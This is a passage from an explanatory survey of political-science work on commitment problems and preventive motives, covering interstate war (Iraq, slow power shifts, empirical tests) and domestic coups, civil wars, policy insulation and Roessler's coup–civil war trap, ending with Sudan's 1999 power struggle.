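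The political scientist David Lake objected that there was very little uncertainty in Washington. In a passage Kocher quotes, he wrote that everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. One could reply that Washington felt certain but could not see what Iraq was doing. This reply saves part of the argument, since the war would probably have been harder to justify if Iraq's real activities had been visible.

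But Lake's objection still matters, because the attackers in Debs and Monteiro's model make reasonable guesses. A government that was nearly certain for good reasons would rarely be wrong. The administration was nearly certain and wrong, so part of the explanation must lie in how it handled the evidence, which the model does not cover. One of Kocher's readers added that several officials had wanted to attack Iraq since the late 1990s. If so, they may have been too ready to believe that Iraq was arming, and may have had other reasons for war.

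### Slow shifts

Krainin showed in 2017 that even a slow shift in power can cause war if it lasts long enough. Debs and Monteiro had set aside economic growth because they thought it usually changes the balance too slowly to cause war. Powell's condition seemed to support them, since it compares the shift from one period to the next with the surplus that peace preserves.

Suppose the rising side gains its 40 percentage points in two steps of 20. In the running example, the surplus is 4 times one period's prize. The first step is a shift of 2.72 and the second a shift of 2.56, so neither meets Powell's condition. But the declining side cares about where it will end up, and over both steps the shift is 5.15, more than the surplus. Even if the rising side handed over the entire prize in both of the first two periods, waiting would be worth only 0.42.

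| Periods the rise takes | Gain per period (points) | Discount factor | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.392 | fights |
| 2 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.422 | fights |
| 4 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.479 | fights |
| 5 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.505 | waits |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.680 | waits |
| 20 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.477 | fights |

The last two rows show the same rise of two points per period. A side with a discount factor of 0.95 accepts it, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 fights at once. For the more patient side, even generous concessions in each of the next twenty years do not make up for what it loses after the rise is complete.

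Economic growth could cause a preventive war even if no government decided to arm. Growth would be harder to deter than a weapons programme, because a country would have to give up its prosperity to avoid an attack. But the declining country would have to care enough about losses decades away to fight over them now. Few leaders expect to hold office that long, and twenty-year forecasts of another country's growth are usually poor.

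### The record between states

Preemptive wars are very rare. Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Chadefaux suggests that such wars may be rare because states see the danger and remove it, for instance by pulling troops back from a border. France did this on 30 July 1914, when its prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German frontier, although the army's commander later reversed the order. Reiter's count fits equally well with Fearon's view that large first-strike advantages are uncommon to begin with.

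Preventive motives are much more common, but early statistical work did not find that they made war more likely. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that the motive was prominent in theories of world politics, yet nobody had tested it across many cases. He defined it in a measurable way and found that it was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. If many pairs of states have a preventive motive and few of them fight, finding the motive in the years before a war does not show that it caused the war.

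Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached a different conclusion. They argued that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected power to change, which data on observed power cannot provide. So they built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This finding is the most direct statistical support for the theory, but it depends on leaders at the time having expected roughly what the model forecasts.

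Krainin, Ramsay and Wang (2022), in *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, tested the theory indirectly. If rising states can avoid war by borrowing to pay their rivals, war should be more likely when borrowing is expensive. They extended Lemke's study of pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and found evidence of this pattern. Their earlier working paper mentions the Great Depression, when American lending to Europe fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929. Such cases make the result hard to interpret, because a depression makes credit scarce but also brings extremists to power and gives governments other reasons for aggression.

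Nuclear programmes come closest to the situation Debs and Monteiro describe, since a government chooses to start one, can partly hide it and must wait years for a weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked a rival's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A state was more likely to do either if it had fought the rival before, if the rival was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Whether a state considered an attack therefore depended on both the coming shift in power and how much it thought it would lose if that particular rival had the bomb.

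### Why the theory is hard to test

Researchers cannot observe what leaders expected, so they have to use a substitute, such as the change in power that actually followed. Williams does this in *Commitment Problems*, an online textbook chapter that compares later shifts in the balance between two states with their likelihood of a military dispute. This approach assumes that leaders foresaw what happened, which they often did not. It can also hide the cases that the theory is about. If a state fights to stop its rival's rise and succeeds, the rival never becomes stronger, so no shift appears in the data.

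Successful deterrence creates a similar gap. If a government decides against a weapons programme because it fears an attack, there will be no programme or war to record, and the archives may not even contain a discussion of the idea. Chadefaux argues more generally that states decide how many weapons to build and which territories to conquer partly by considering how others would react, so they avoid many dangerous shifts without negotiating over them.

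The pairs of states that do go through a large shift are therefore unusual. In some, relations were good enough that the rising side saw little risk of attack, and in others it thought it could hide what it was doing. A weak statistical link between shifts and war could mean that leaders seldom act on preventive motives, or that they take these motives seriously enough to avoid giving rivals a reason to attack. Lemke's result does not show which is true. But a theory that can explain both war and its absence so easily gets little support from either, so there is good reason to give more weight to predictions that could have failed, such as the one about the cost of borrowing.

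### What the theory requires of beliefs

*Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* traces the motive for preventive war to leaders' beliefs, which need not be true. Leaders must think their state is losing ground to a rival and fear the consequences. Levy expected the motive to be stronger the faster they think their state is declining and the further behind they expect it to fall. He also expected it to depend on how likely they think a later war is.

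Misjudging the size of a power shift can change whether the declining side fights. Suppose the rising side in the running example will gain only 20 points, but the declining side expects it to gain 40. The declining side will fight to prevent a decline it would have accepted had it known the true figure. If it instead expects 20 points and the real gain is 40, it will wait and later receive only 0.36, when it could have expected 0.48 from fighting. Underestimates like this keep the peace and attract less attention, so a list of famous preventive wars will make leaders look more prone to exaggerate threats than they are.

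Standard models assume that states know about coming shifts in power in advance. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) studied what happens when states must instead estimate these shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. They found that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. A state that does not foresee a sudden shift has no reason to act before it. By the time it notices, its rival is already stronger and the best moment to fight has passed.

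In the main models both sides also expect the same shift. War becomes more likely if they disagree about it. Suppose the declining side expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by 28 percentage points. If the rival expects this too, it will give up almost the whole prize in the first period because it expects much more later, and the declining side will be just willing to wait. But if the rival doesn't expect its power to grow, it will give up at most 0.68 of the first period's prize. Waiting is then worth 0.467 to the declining side, less than the 0.48 it expects from fighting, so it attacks.

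A false belief about a coming shift in power can lead to an attack only if the side that expects to decline also thinks that acting now would stop the shift, or would secure something the stronger rival could not later take away. A government convinced that a rival will soon have a decisive weapon may still do nothing if it doesn't know where the weapon is or expects the rival to rebuild it within a year. The same is true if the weapon will never work, or if the government fears an AI lead that turns out to be impossible.

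## Factions inside a state: coups, purges and entrenchment as preventive moves

A court can hold two factions to a contract, but it has trouble enforcing a deal about who governs, because the winner appoints the judges and commands the army. A president who steps down in return for a promise of immunity has to rely on prosecutors who answer to his successor.

The problem is more serious when a new government controls more of the state. If judges keep their posts and officers refuse illegal orders, the losing side still has some protection. Powell expects factions to have the most trouble keeping promises in weakly institutionalised states, where the government has no effective monopoly on force.

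*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) describes a powerful army as both useful and dangerous to a ruling elite. It helps the elite hold off democracy, but it also threatens any democracy that follows until the new government reforms the army. Officers who expect the reform have a reason to act before it happens. The new leaders could promise to leave the army alone, but nothing would stop them from breaking that promise once the officers were weaker.

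### Power that comes and goes

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) showed that models of coups, civil wars and legislation share the structure of the preventive war model. In each, one side is temporarily strong, and its rival cannot immediately concede enough to keep it from using that strength.

Power in these domestic models rises and falls partly by chance, so the strong side has to guess how long its opportunity will last, whereas in the model of two states power shifts once and everyone knows when. Powell's condition still applies, with the rival's expected lock-in payoff in place of a known one.

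### Coups in bad years

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a rich elite and a poor majority who compete to set taxes. In a democracy the majority sets them, and the elite can respond with a coup. A coup temporarily disrupts the economy, but the elite has less income to lose during a recession, so it is strongest then.

Suppose taxes cost the elite 2 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so escaping them forever is worth 20. A coup that costs the elite 25 in a normal year is not worthwhile, but in a recession it might cost only 12. The majority can suspend this year's taxes, but the elite would still gain 18 by escaping all the later ones. The majority would have to suspend taxes for five years to make the coup unprofitable. The recession will probably end long before that, and the threat of a coup will end with it. The elite expects taxes to return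 then, so it stages the coup while the recession lasts.

This example leaves out later recessions. In the full model, frequent recessions make democracy easier to preserve. The threat of a coup keeps returning, so the majority has to keep cutting taxes, which makes its promise of low taxes more believable.

When the elite governs, the positions are reversed. In a recession, the poor have less to lose from revolution, and the elite would like to promise them a larger share of income. If a temporary transfer is not enough, the elite can extend the vote. Voting rights are more believable than a promise because they let the poor set future taxes. But the elite may take power back in the next recession, and a very unequal country can keep switching between democracy and elite rule. Argentina had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, each after a period of mass democracy.

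The clearest preventive moves in Acemoglu and Robinson's account are coups against land reform. Distributing land more equally would reduce later pressure for high taxes, and with it the elite's reason for a coup. But landowners who expect the reform have a strong reason to prevent it. Their examples are Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

They also cite statistical work by Przeworski and colleagues showing that recessions make coups significantly more likely. This fits the model, but a recession also makes a government unpopular and leaves it with less money to pay its soldiers. More direct support for the commitment-problem explanation would be evidence that elites feared what the government would do to them as it recovered.

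### Wars that begin when the government is weak

*Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) applies similar reasoning to rebels who want to control their own region. These rebels are strongest when the government is weak, for instance after an economic collapse or the death of a dictator. The government would rather offer them autonomy than fight, but it will probably recover and then take the autonomy back.

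In one example, a region is worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. The government is strong in nine years out of ten, and the rebels can start a war only in the tenth, when it is weak. During a war, each side gets 0.2 a year from the region and has a 10% chance of winning each year. A rebel victory is permanent, while a government victory brings peace until the government is next weak.

With δ at 0.9, starting a war in a year when the government is weak is worth about 4.7 to the rebels. The region's whole future is worth 10, so the government could keep at most 5.3 under a deal that satisfied them. But it could expect about 5.5, even allowing for later wars, by giving them the whole region this year and then taking everything whenever it was strong. It would therefore break any deal generous enough to prevent the war.

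If the government were weak every other year, the rebels could get about 5.6 from war and the government only about 2.0 from breaking its word. The total is well below 10, so a deal could last. As with recessions, promises are easier to believe when the threat recurs often.

The war in this example lasts five years on average. If each side had a 2% chance of winning in a given year, the average would be 25 years. A war can last that long even if both sides judge their chances correctly, and rebels who earn enough from drugs or diamonds may keep fighting with no hope of winning.

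Fearon's model also covers coups, with junior officers in place of rebels and higher pay in place of autonomy. Plotters have an extra reason not to negotiate, because officers who reveal their plans will probably go to prison, while a rebel army in the mountains can state its terms and go on fighting. Coups also succeed or fail quickly, depending on whether the rest of the army joins in. Among 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, Fearon estimated a median length of 2.1 years for those that grew out of coups or popular revolutions, and 9.0 years for the others.

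Some of the longest wars set a regional minority against settlers from the country's dominant group. Even if the government promised to protect the minority's land, both sides would know that poor farmers elsewhere would soon press the government to allow more settlement. This fits the model well, but Fearon found the pattern before he built the model to explain it. He called the mechanism a conjecture and wrote that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases to test the patterns he found.

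Attempts to end civil wars provide better evidence that enforcement matters. Walter found in *Committing to Peace* that talks almost always succeeded if an outside party helped to enforce or verify the settlement, and almost always failed otherwise. Fearon and Laitin point out in *Civil War Termination* that both sides keep their armies after a peace deal between states, whereas rebels who disband after a civil war cannot punish a government that cheats. Walter's result may overstate what outsiders achieve, since they may prefer to help where peace already looks likely.

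### Policies built to outlast a government

A party that expects to lose power can also protect its policies without using force. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) studied two parties that take turns in office. Each can overturn the other's policies or leave them alone. It can also insulate its own, for example by giving an agency rules so detailed that the next government will struggle to redirect it. These rules also make the agency clumsier and harder for the party itself to control.

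Suppose a party gets a payoff of 1 in a period when only its own policy is in force, 0.7 when both parties' policies are, and 0 when only its rival's is. If the two hold office equally often and always overturn each other's policies, each gets 0.5 on average. Each gets 0.7 if they leave each other's policies in place. Patient parties can sustain this restraint because each will soon have a chance to retaliate if the other breaks it.

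Suppose that one of them wins only a fifth of the time. The stronger party gets 0.8 by overturning everything, so it has no reason to settle for 0.7. The weaker party could promise to cooperate but could rarely punish a betrayal. When it is in office, though, it is temporarily strong and can insulate its policy. If insulation reduces the policy's value by a fifth, the weaker party can secure at least 0.56 in every period, compared with an average of 0.2 if it does nothing.

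De Figueiredo's prediction contradicts earlier work by Terry Moe, who argued that politicians insulate their policies because they are unsure of staying in power. In de Figueiredo's model, uncertainty about who will win makes restraint easier, and the party most likely to insulate its policies is one that is almost sure to lose.

Some evidence from American states supports him. A line-item veto lets a governor strike individual items from a budget. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose one when they were politically weak and only briefly controlled the legislature. He and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose control soon.

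Powell considers this the strongest direct evidence for the mechanism, but he explains why it may not carry over to coups and wars. In a two-party legislature, a change of a few seats can transfer all the powers of the majority at once, which explains how a shift can be both large and sudden. Where no such rule exists, it is less clear what would make power shift so fast. Even for legislatures, the findings depend on how researchers measure electoral uncertainty and insulation, and *Strategic Delegation?* notes that political scientists disagree about how to measure both.

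Governments can limit what their successors can do in other ways. Powell cites models in which a party runs up public debt so that its opponents will have less to spend. In others, a ruler refuses to build something useful because it would help his opponents.

Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1 this period and an 80% chance of still being in power to collect 1 in the next. Ignoring discounting, he expects a total of 1.8. A project that costs 0.1 now would raise next period's revenue to 1.5. If it didn't affect his hold on power, he would build it and expect 2.1. But if it brought people together in ways that helped them organise against him, and so cut his chance of staying in power to 40%, he would expect only 1.5 and would not build it. The opposition would gain by promising him a share of the extra revenue, but he could not hold them to that promise.

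### Why parties usually accept defeat

Any election can shift power away from the government, yet most governments that lose leave office peacefully. Suppose a faction in office receives benefits of 1 per period and has a discount factor δ of 0.9. It could try to seize permanent control by cancelling the next election and arresting its opponents. The attempt would succeed with probability 0.6 and destroy 20% of all benefits, and the faction would get nothing if it failed. Permanent control without damage would be worth 10, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8.

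If the faction expects to lose office forever and receive only 0.1 per period afterwards, waiting is worth 1 now and 0.9 later, or 1.9 in total, so it seizes power. If office alternates and the faction expects half of all future benefits, waiting is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so it accepts defeat.

| Expected benefits per period after leaving office | Chance that a seizure succeeds | Seizing power | Waiting | Choice |
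|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | seizes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 | waits |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | waits |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 | seizes |

A faction facing permanent defeat could make a deal with its opponent that benefits both. If the opponent promised the faction 0.45 per period, waiting would be worth 5.05 to the faction and 4.95 to the opponent, compared with the 3.2 the opponent could expect if the faction tried to seize power. But after taking office, the opponent could cut the payment to 0.1, and the faction would no longer have the means to resist.

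Alternation in office makes such a payment unnecessary. With a 60% chance of a successful seizure, the faction will wait if it expects at least 42% of future benefits. If it gets a benefit of 1 in office and 0.1 in opposition, a 36% chance of winning each later election is enough.

Przeworski made the general argument in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), where he described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. Losers accept the result because they expect to do better by competing again than by trying to overthrow the system. No outside power has to enforce the rules, so political scientists call such a democracy self-enforcing.

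Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, focused on whether a seizure of power would succeed. A ruler who breaks the rules usually needs many people to go along. Citizens could stop him by resisting together, but each may hesitate without knowing what the others will do. A constitution helps by making clear what counts as a violation. In the example, if expected resistance cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, even a faction that expects to lose office forever will leave peacefully.

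Both kinds of protection have limits. In the last row of the table, a faction with good prospects at later elections seizes power anyway because it has a 70% chance of success. Alternation also protects democracy only if the faction expects the winner to hold fair elections. If the faction sees more than about a 19% chance that its opponent will end fair elections and leave it with 0.1 per period, it does better by seizing power. Its opponent may know this and have the same fear, so each side can have a reason to entrench itself first even if both would rather keep alternating.

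### When a loss looks permanent

The American South seceded in 1860–61, after Abraham Lincoln won the November 1860 presidential election without carrying any slave state. Many slaveholders thought they could not reverse that result. From about 1820 until 1850, Congress had kept the numbers of free and slave states roughly equal, which let Southern senators block laws against slavery. Weingast argued that this balance had made the federal government's promises to the South believable. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and settlers were likely to create more free states in the West.

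Seven states seceded before Lincoln took office, although he had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. Shortly before his inauguration, Congress approved a constitutional amendment to the same effect, but none of the seven came back. This is what one would expect if they feared what a growing Northern majority would do later, whatever Lincoln intended.

But slavery in the existing states was in no immediate danger from a constitutional amendment. Three quarters of the states would have had to ratify one, so the 15 slave states could have blocked it as long as the country had fewer than 60 states. Alexander Stephens, who soon became the Confederacy's vice president, told Georgia's legislators in November 1860 that Lincoln could do little because his opponents would control Congress.

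The other eight slave states faced the same national trend, but none left before the fighting began. Four joined the Confederacy after Lincoln called for troops, and four never did. The seven that left early depended more heavily on slavery, and their leaders also objected to keeping it out of the western territories. Expected decline probably helps explain the timing, but how determined each state was to preserve slavery seems to better explain which states left first.

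Newly independent states can create a similar problem for minorities. In Fearon's summary of his earlier work, a minority may fight because it expects military power to shift towards the new state, which could then withdraw any autonomy it had promised. His main example was the Serbs of Croatia's Krajina region, who expected to become a minority in an independent Croatia after nationalists won the 1990 election. The new state's army was weak at first and the Serbs had the support of the much stronger Yugoslav army, but they could not expect this advantage to last. In 1995 Croatia's rebuilt army retook the Krajina within days, and most of its Serbs fled.

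Power did later shift, but that does not show that fear of the shift started the war. Szayna and Zanini's *The Yugoslav Retrospective Case* focuses on the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and his attempt to mobilise Serbs and change the Yugoslav federation in their favour. On this view, Serb leaders were trying to gain power, not just to avoid losing it.

In *The Rationality of Fear*, de Figueiredo and Weingast explain why ordinary Serbs might have followed Milošević. He claimed that Croats were planning violence. Most Serbs could not tell who was causing the growing tension, and the Croatian government's actions seemed to confirm his claim. If Serbs had known that he was provoking the tension, they would have had less reason to support him.

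This account is compatible with Fearon's, but it adds private information. Serbs in Fearon's model would distrust a Croatian promise even if they knew it was sincere, because Croatia could change its mind once it was stronger. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's account, better information about Croatian intentions might have prevented the war. Fearon also needs to explain why many minorities did not fight. Estonia and Latvia became independent in 1991 with large Russian-speaking minorities, and neither had a civil war.

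*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) applies similar reasoning to the deliberate killing or expulsion of civilians. If groups will later divide public revenue according to their size, a group that now controls the army can permanently reduce its rival's share by killing or expelling the rival's members. The incentive is greatest when a country has a lot of natural wealth to divide and people's labour adds little to it. The group in control has reason to act quickly when it expects to hand over or share power soon.

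Rwanda in 1994 fits part of this pattern. A peace agreement signed in August 1993 would have given the mainly Tutsi rebels government posts, 40% of the army's soldiers and half of its officers. Hutu extremists opposed the agreement, and the genocide of the Tutsi began the following April. But it began after someone shot down the president's plane, while the rebels were a military threat, and historians disagree about how far in advance the genocide's leaders had planned it. Rwanda also had little natural wealth to divide. Fear of losing power may explain why some leaders wanted to destroy the agreement, but not why so many other people took part in the killing.

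### Factions without clear boundaries

In these cases the two sides are often hard to identify. The slave states did not act together, and Serbs in Belgrade and the Krajina did not always want the same things. A leader who makes a deal may be unable to speak for the whole group, or may lose his position to someone who rejects the deal. Two-actor models leave these problems out. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player. They assume that its members will join a profitable coup because each expects a private reward, and note that landowners who backed the coup in Chile got their land back.

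Divisions within a government can cause a foreign war that the country as a whole has no reason to fight. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose the country has a 60% chance of winning, war destroys 20% of the prize, and the faction out of power gets a tenth of whatever the country has. The ruling faction has a 30% chance of keeping power in peace and a 90% chance after a victory. War is worth about 39% of the prize to the ruling faction, while peace would be worth only 34% even if the foreign state gave up the entire prize. The domestic opposition would gain by promising the ruling faction a larger share, but might not keep that promise once in power.

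With three factions, a change of alliance can shift power faster than an election or recession. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) studied purges among three rulers who divide the benefits of office according to their strength. Any of them can attack another, alone or with an ally, and the stronger side usually wins.

Suppose two rulers each hold 40% of the power and a third holds 20%. In one version of the model, the two stronger rulers have a 94% chance of removing the third if they attack together. If they succeed, each can expect half of everything, whether they share it or fight over it. Attacking therefore gives each an expected share of 47%, more than the 40% they get in peace, so they attack even though they may turn on each other next.

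Polborn and Polborn compare this to the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then removed Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and later turned on those three. Each group of allies helped make Stalin too powerful for it to control.

Fear of betrayal can also keep the peace. In a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the stronger side always wins, and a weak ruler may refuse to join an attack because he knows he would be the next victim. Polborn and Polborn build on this model by giving the weaker side some chance of winning, and find that this kind of peace becomes much less stable.

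In Polborn and Polborn's model, rulers attack because the winners can divide what the losers had, not because they expect a rival to grow stronger in peacetime. A purge is therefore poor evidence of a preventive motive unless there is also some sign that the rulers feared their victims would grow stronger.

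## The coup–civil war trap

A leader who seizes power usually needs allies, and the allies expect ministries and army commands in return. Those posts also give them the means to remove him. He can keep them in government and risk a coup, or dismiss them and risk that they go home and start a rebellion. The political scientist Philip Roessler calls this dilemma the coup–civil war trap and used it to explain why many African rulers have shut whole ethnic groups out of government even though doing so made civil war more likely.

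### How allies become threats

The argument applies to states whose institutions are weak outside the capital. As Bleck (2020) explains in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, a review of Roessler's book, such a government has no formal means of watching or controlling people in distant regions. It relies on leaders from those regions, who know what is happening there and can calm people or turn them against troublemakers. The ruler gains access to their networks by giving them a share in government.

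Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, traces the danger of such power-sharing to a commitment problem. Factions that took power together also share control of the army and police. They could all gain by continuing to share power, but each has officers who might seize full control on its behalf, and none can convince the others that it will never use them.

Each faction therefore tries to protect itself by placing people it trusts in the security forces. These precautions look much like preparations for a coup. A minister who fears dismissal and a minister who plans to take over would both want a friend in command of the tanks near the palace. Scholars call this a security dilemma, because what one side does to feel safer makes the other less safe. A rival faction responds by promoting more of its own people, which gives the first more reason to worry. Hendrix, in another review of the book,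 notes that this gives members of the coalition an incentive to strike first.

The ruler is often in the best position to act first, since he can dismiss officers by decree and doesn't have to recruit fellow plotters. But a purge takes time, and its targets may act before he finishes. Harkness observes in *When Soldiers Rebel* that Kenya's only coup attempt came while President Moi was dismantling the ethnically stacked army he had inherited from Kenyatta.

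A ruler who has broken with one ally also has to decide what to do about the ally's friends. Most will claim to be loyal, whether or not they are. *Risking War*, Roessler's doctoral dissertation (2007), argues that rulers use ethnicity as a shortcut for judging loyalty. They remove all members of the group they suspect, including people who would have stayed loyal, and replace them with members of groups they trust.

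Excluding a rival group from government makes a coup less likely because fewer potential enemies hold posts near the ruler. It also leaves him with few people who can tell him what is happening in the group's home region or persuade its leaders to stay out of a revolt. If a revolt breaks out, his army doesn't know who the rebels are. It may attack whole villages, which gives survivors a reason to join the rebels.

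Roessler changed his explanation between the dissertation and the article. In the dissertation, he explains exclusion mainly as a response to private information, since the ruler cannot tell loyal followers from traitors. If that were the whole problem, a ruler with excellent spies could safely keep his loyal allies. In the article, the main problem is commitment, and spies help less with that because an ally who has no plans for a coup today may still be tempted next year if the ruler is ill or the best troops are away at the border.

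### Why a ruler might choose civil war

Civil wars usually do far more damage to a country than coups. But a coup may take only a few hours and a few units in the capital. A rebellion usually begins far from the capital with a few fighters, who have to find weapons and win support before they can threaten the government. This gives the ruler time to raise militias, ask foreign governments for help or buy off some of the rebels. David Laitin, in his endorsement of Roessler (2016), says that presidents choosing between a coup from within the palace and a war from the far periphery prefer the war.

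Suppose half of all coup attempts succeed, while rebels overthrow the government in only one in five civil wars. In the table below, excluding the rival reduces the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 10% to 2% and raises the yearly chance of a new civil war from 1% to 8%.

| Yearly risk | Rival included | Rival excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 10% | 2% |
| New civil war | 1% | 8% |
| Overthrow by a coup | 5% | 1% |
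| Overthrow by rebels | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Overthrow by either | 5.2% | 2.6% |

Excluding rivals from government makes civil war eight times as likely but halves the ruler's risk of losing power. Most of the people who would die in the war have no say in the ruler's decision.

If rebels won more than about 57% of wars and the other numbers stayed the same, the ruler would do better to keep his rival in government. Rebels do sometimes win, as Idriss Déby did in Chad in 1990 after launching his rebellion from Darfur, in neighbouring Sudan. A rival with many armed followers close to the capital might be as dangerous outside the government as in it, which is one reason some rulers share power anyway.

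### When sharing is the source of the danger

In the basic model of preventive war, one side grows stronger whatever its rival does, whereas in Roessler's theory the ruler himself strengthens the ally he comes to fear. An ally who fears being cheated may ask for a bigger share in government. If the ruler gives him another ministry or brigade, a coup becomes easier.

The ruler could offer money instead, which is safer for him, but if the ally has no soldiers or officials of his own, the ruler can stop the payments whenever he likes. An army command protects the ally against this because he can threaten to use it. The concession the ally would find most believable is therefore also the most dangerous for the ruler. Rivals who bargain over strategically important land face a similar difficulty, although the ally's new command may be much closer to the ruler's home.

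This can cause a purge even when the allies' relative strength isn't changing. Two factions might be equally strong for years and each still fear a surprise attack by the other. In the earlier example, where fighting destroyed 20% of the prize, the advantage of striking first had to exceed 25 percentage points before very patient rivals would fight. If a quick coup destroyed only 5%, an advantage of just over five points would be enough.

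That calculation assumes that the struggle ends with the coup or purge. If both factions expect the loser to start a long civil war, they have more to lose by breaking up, and a small first-strike advantage may no longer tempt them. So the danger of civil war can also help hold a coalition together, provided the faction considering a strike takes it seriously.

A purge is preventive if the ruler thinks his ally is slowly gaining control of the army, and preemptive if he thinks a coup is about to happen. He may not know which danger he faces, and he has a reason to claim afterwards that he only just stopped a plot.

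### What the statistics show

Roessler's main tests use the Ethnic Power Relations data set, whose original version covers 1946 to 2005. It lists the politically relevant ethnic groups in each country and rates their access to central government each year, so each observation is one group in one year. A group counts as excluded if its representatives have no real influence on the central executive, even if they govern their own region. Roessler added his own data on the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions in Africa.

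"The Enemy Within" (Roessler, 2011) found that ethnic exclusion in sub-Saharan Africa lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. The fall in coups is unsurprising, since a group without senior officers or ministers would find it hard to organise one. The rise in rebellions is more informative, because it would not occur if rulers excluded only weak and harmless groups.

He also found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the people who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic group were sixteen times as likely to rebel as when they were represented at the top of the regime.

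Rebellion can still be unlikely after a purge makes it sixteen times as likely. If the yearly chance of rebellion were 0.25% while the allies were in government, it would be 4% after a purge, and about 12% of purged groups would rebel within three years. A ruler might therefore reasonably hope to purge allies without facing a rebellion.

The comparison also cannot show that exclusion caused all the additional rebellions. Rulers probably purge allies with whom relations have already broken down. Some of these allies might have rebelled even if they had kept their posts. Others might have been planning a coup and turned to rebellion when the ruler removed them, in which case they would have been violent either way.

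Roessler (2016), in *Ethnic politics and state power in Africa*, tested the trade-off across 35 African countries and looked separately at civil wars between former co-conspirators. His earlier dissertation did not rely on researchers' classifications of ethnic groups' access to power. In it, he studied 40 African countries from independence to 1999 and found that civil war was significantly more likely to begin within five years of a failed coup or a similar crisis. Purges, exclusion and indiscriminate state violence also increased after such crises. This fits the idea that frightened rulers bring wars on themselves, but a country where officers attempt coups may also be close to civil war for other reasons.

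When Roessler wrote his dissertation in 2007, Ghana, Benin and Burkina Faso had each had at least five successful coups but no civil war. He wrote that his argument would lead one to expect exclusion and war in such countries, and left explaining these exceptions to later work.

Jonathan Powell (not the Powell of the bargaining models) studied the same trade-off in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), with more attention to how rulers organise their armies. Many rulers build presidential guards and other special units to protect themselves from the regular forces. Powell found that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the risk of civil war. This suggests that the trade-off does not come only from ethnic politics, since a ruler could weaken his army by building such units without excluding any particular group.

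### Sudan and the war in Darfur

Sudan's Islamic movement took power in 1989 through a coup by sympathetic army officers. General Omar al-Bashir became head of state, but the movement's real leader was Hassan al-Turabi, who had run it since 1965. The new rulers jailed Turabi for a while to hide the movement's part in the coup, because they feared that Egypt or the United States might try to reverse it. While Turabi was in prison, his deputy, Ali Osman Taha, managed daily business and grew close to Bashir and other officers. Turabi later told Roessler that they had kept him in prison longer than planned, and that the alliance between Bashir and Taha began then.

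In 1995 a group in the security services helped Egyptian militants try to assassinate Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. According to people close to both leaders, neither Bashir nor Turabi had known about the plot. Both were furious that the group had acted on its own, and they began breaking it up. They moved the head of external security, Nafie Ali Nafie, to the agriculture department. His group concluded that it had to get rid of Turabi before he weakened it further.

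Turabi then tried to reduce the power of the presidency and the army by changing the constitution. By late 1999 parliament was about to vote on amendments to let voters choose the regional governors, whom Bashir had appointed until then. Turabi also wanted to let parliament remove the president by a two-thirds vote. About 10,000 delegates had cheered Turabi on at the party's conference in October, so Bashir could not expect to defeat him within the party. On 12 December, two days before the vote, Bashir suspended parliament and declared a state of emergency.

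Bashir's move was preventive in the ordinary sense. The amendments would have transferred power to Turabi's supporters on a known date, so Bashir used his control of the army while he still had the advantage. Turabi could have promised to leave him in office, but parliament could still have removed him later. Bashir had reason to act even if a sudden attack was unlikely.

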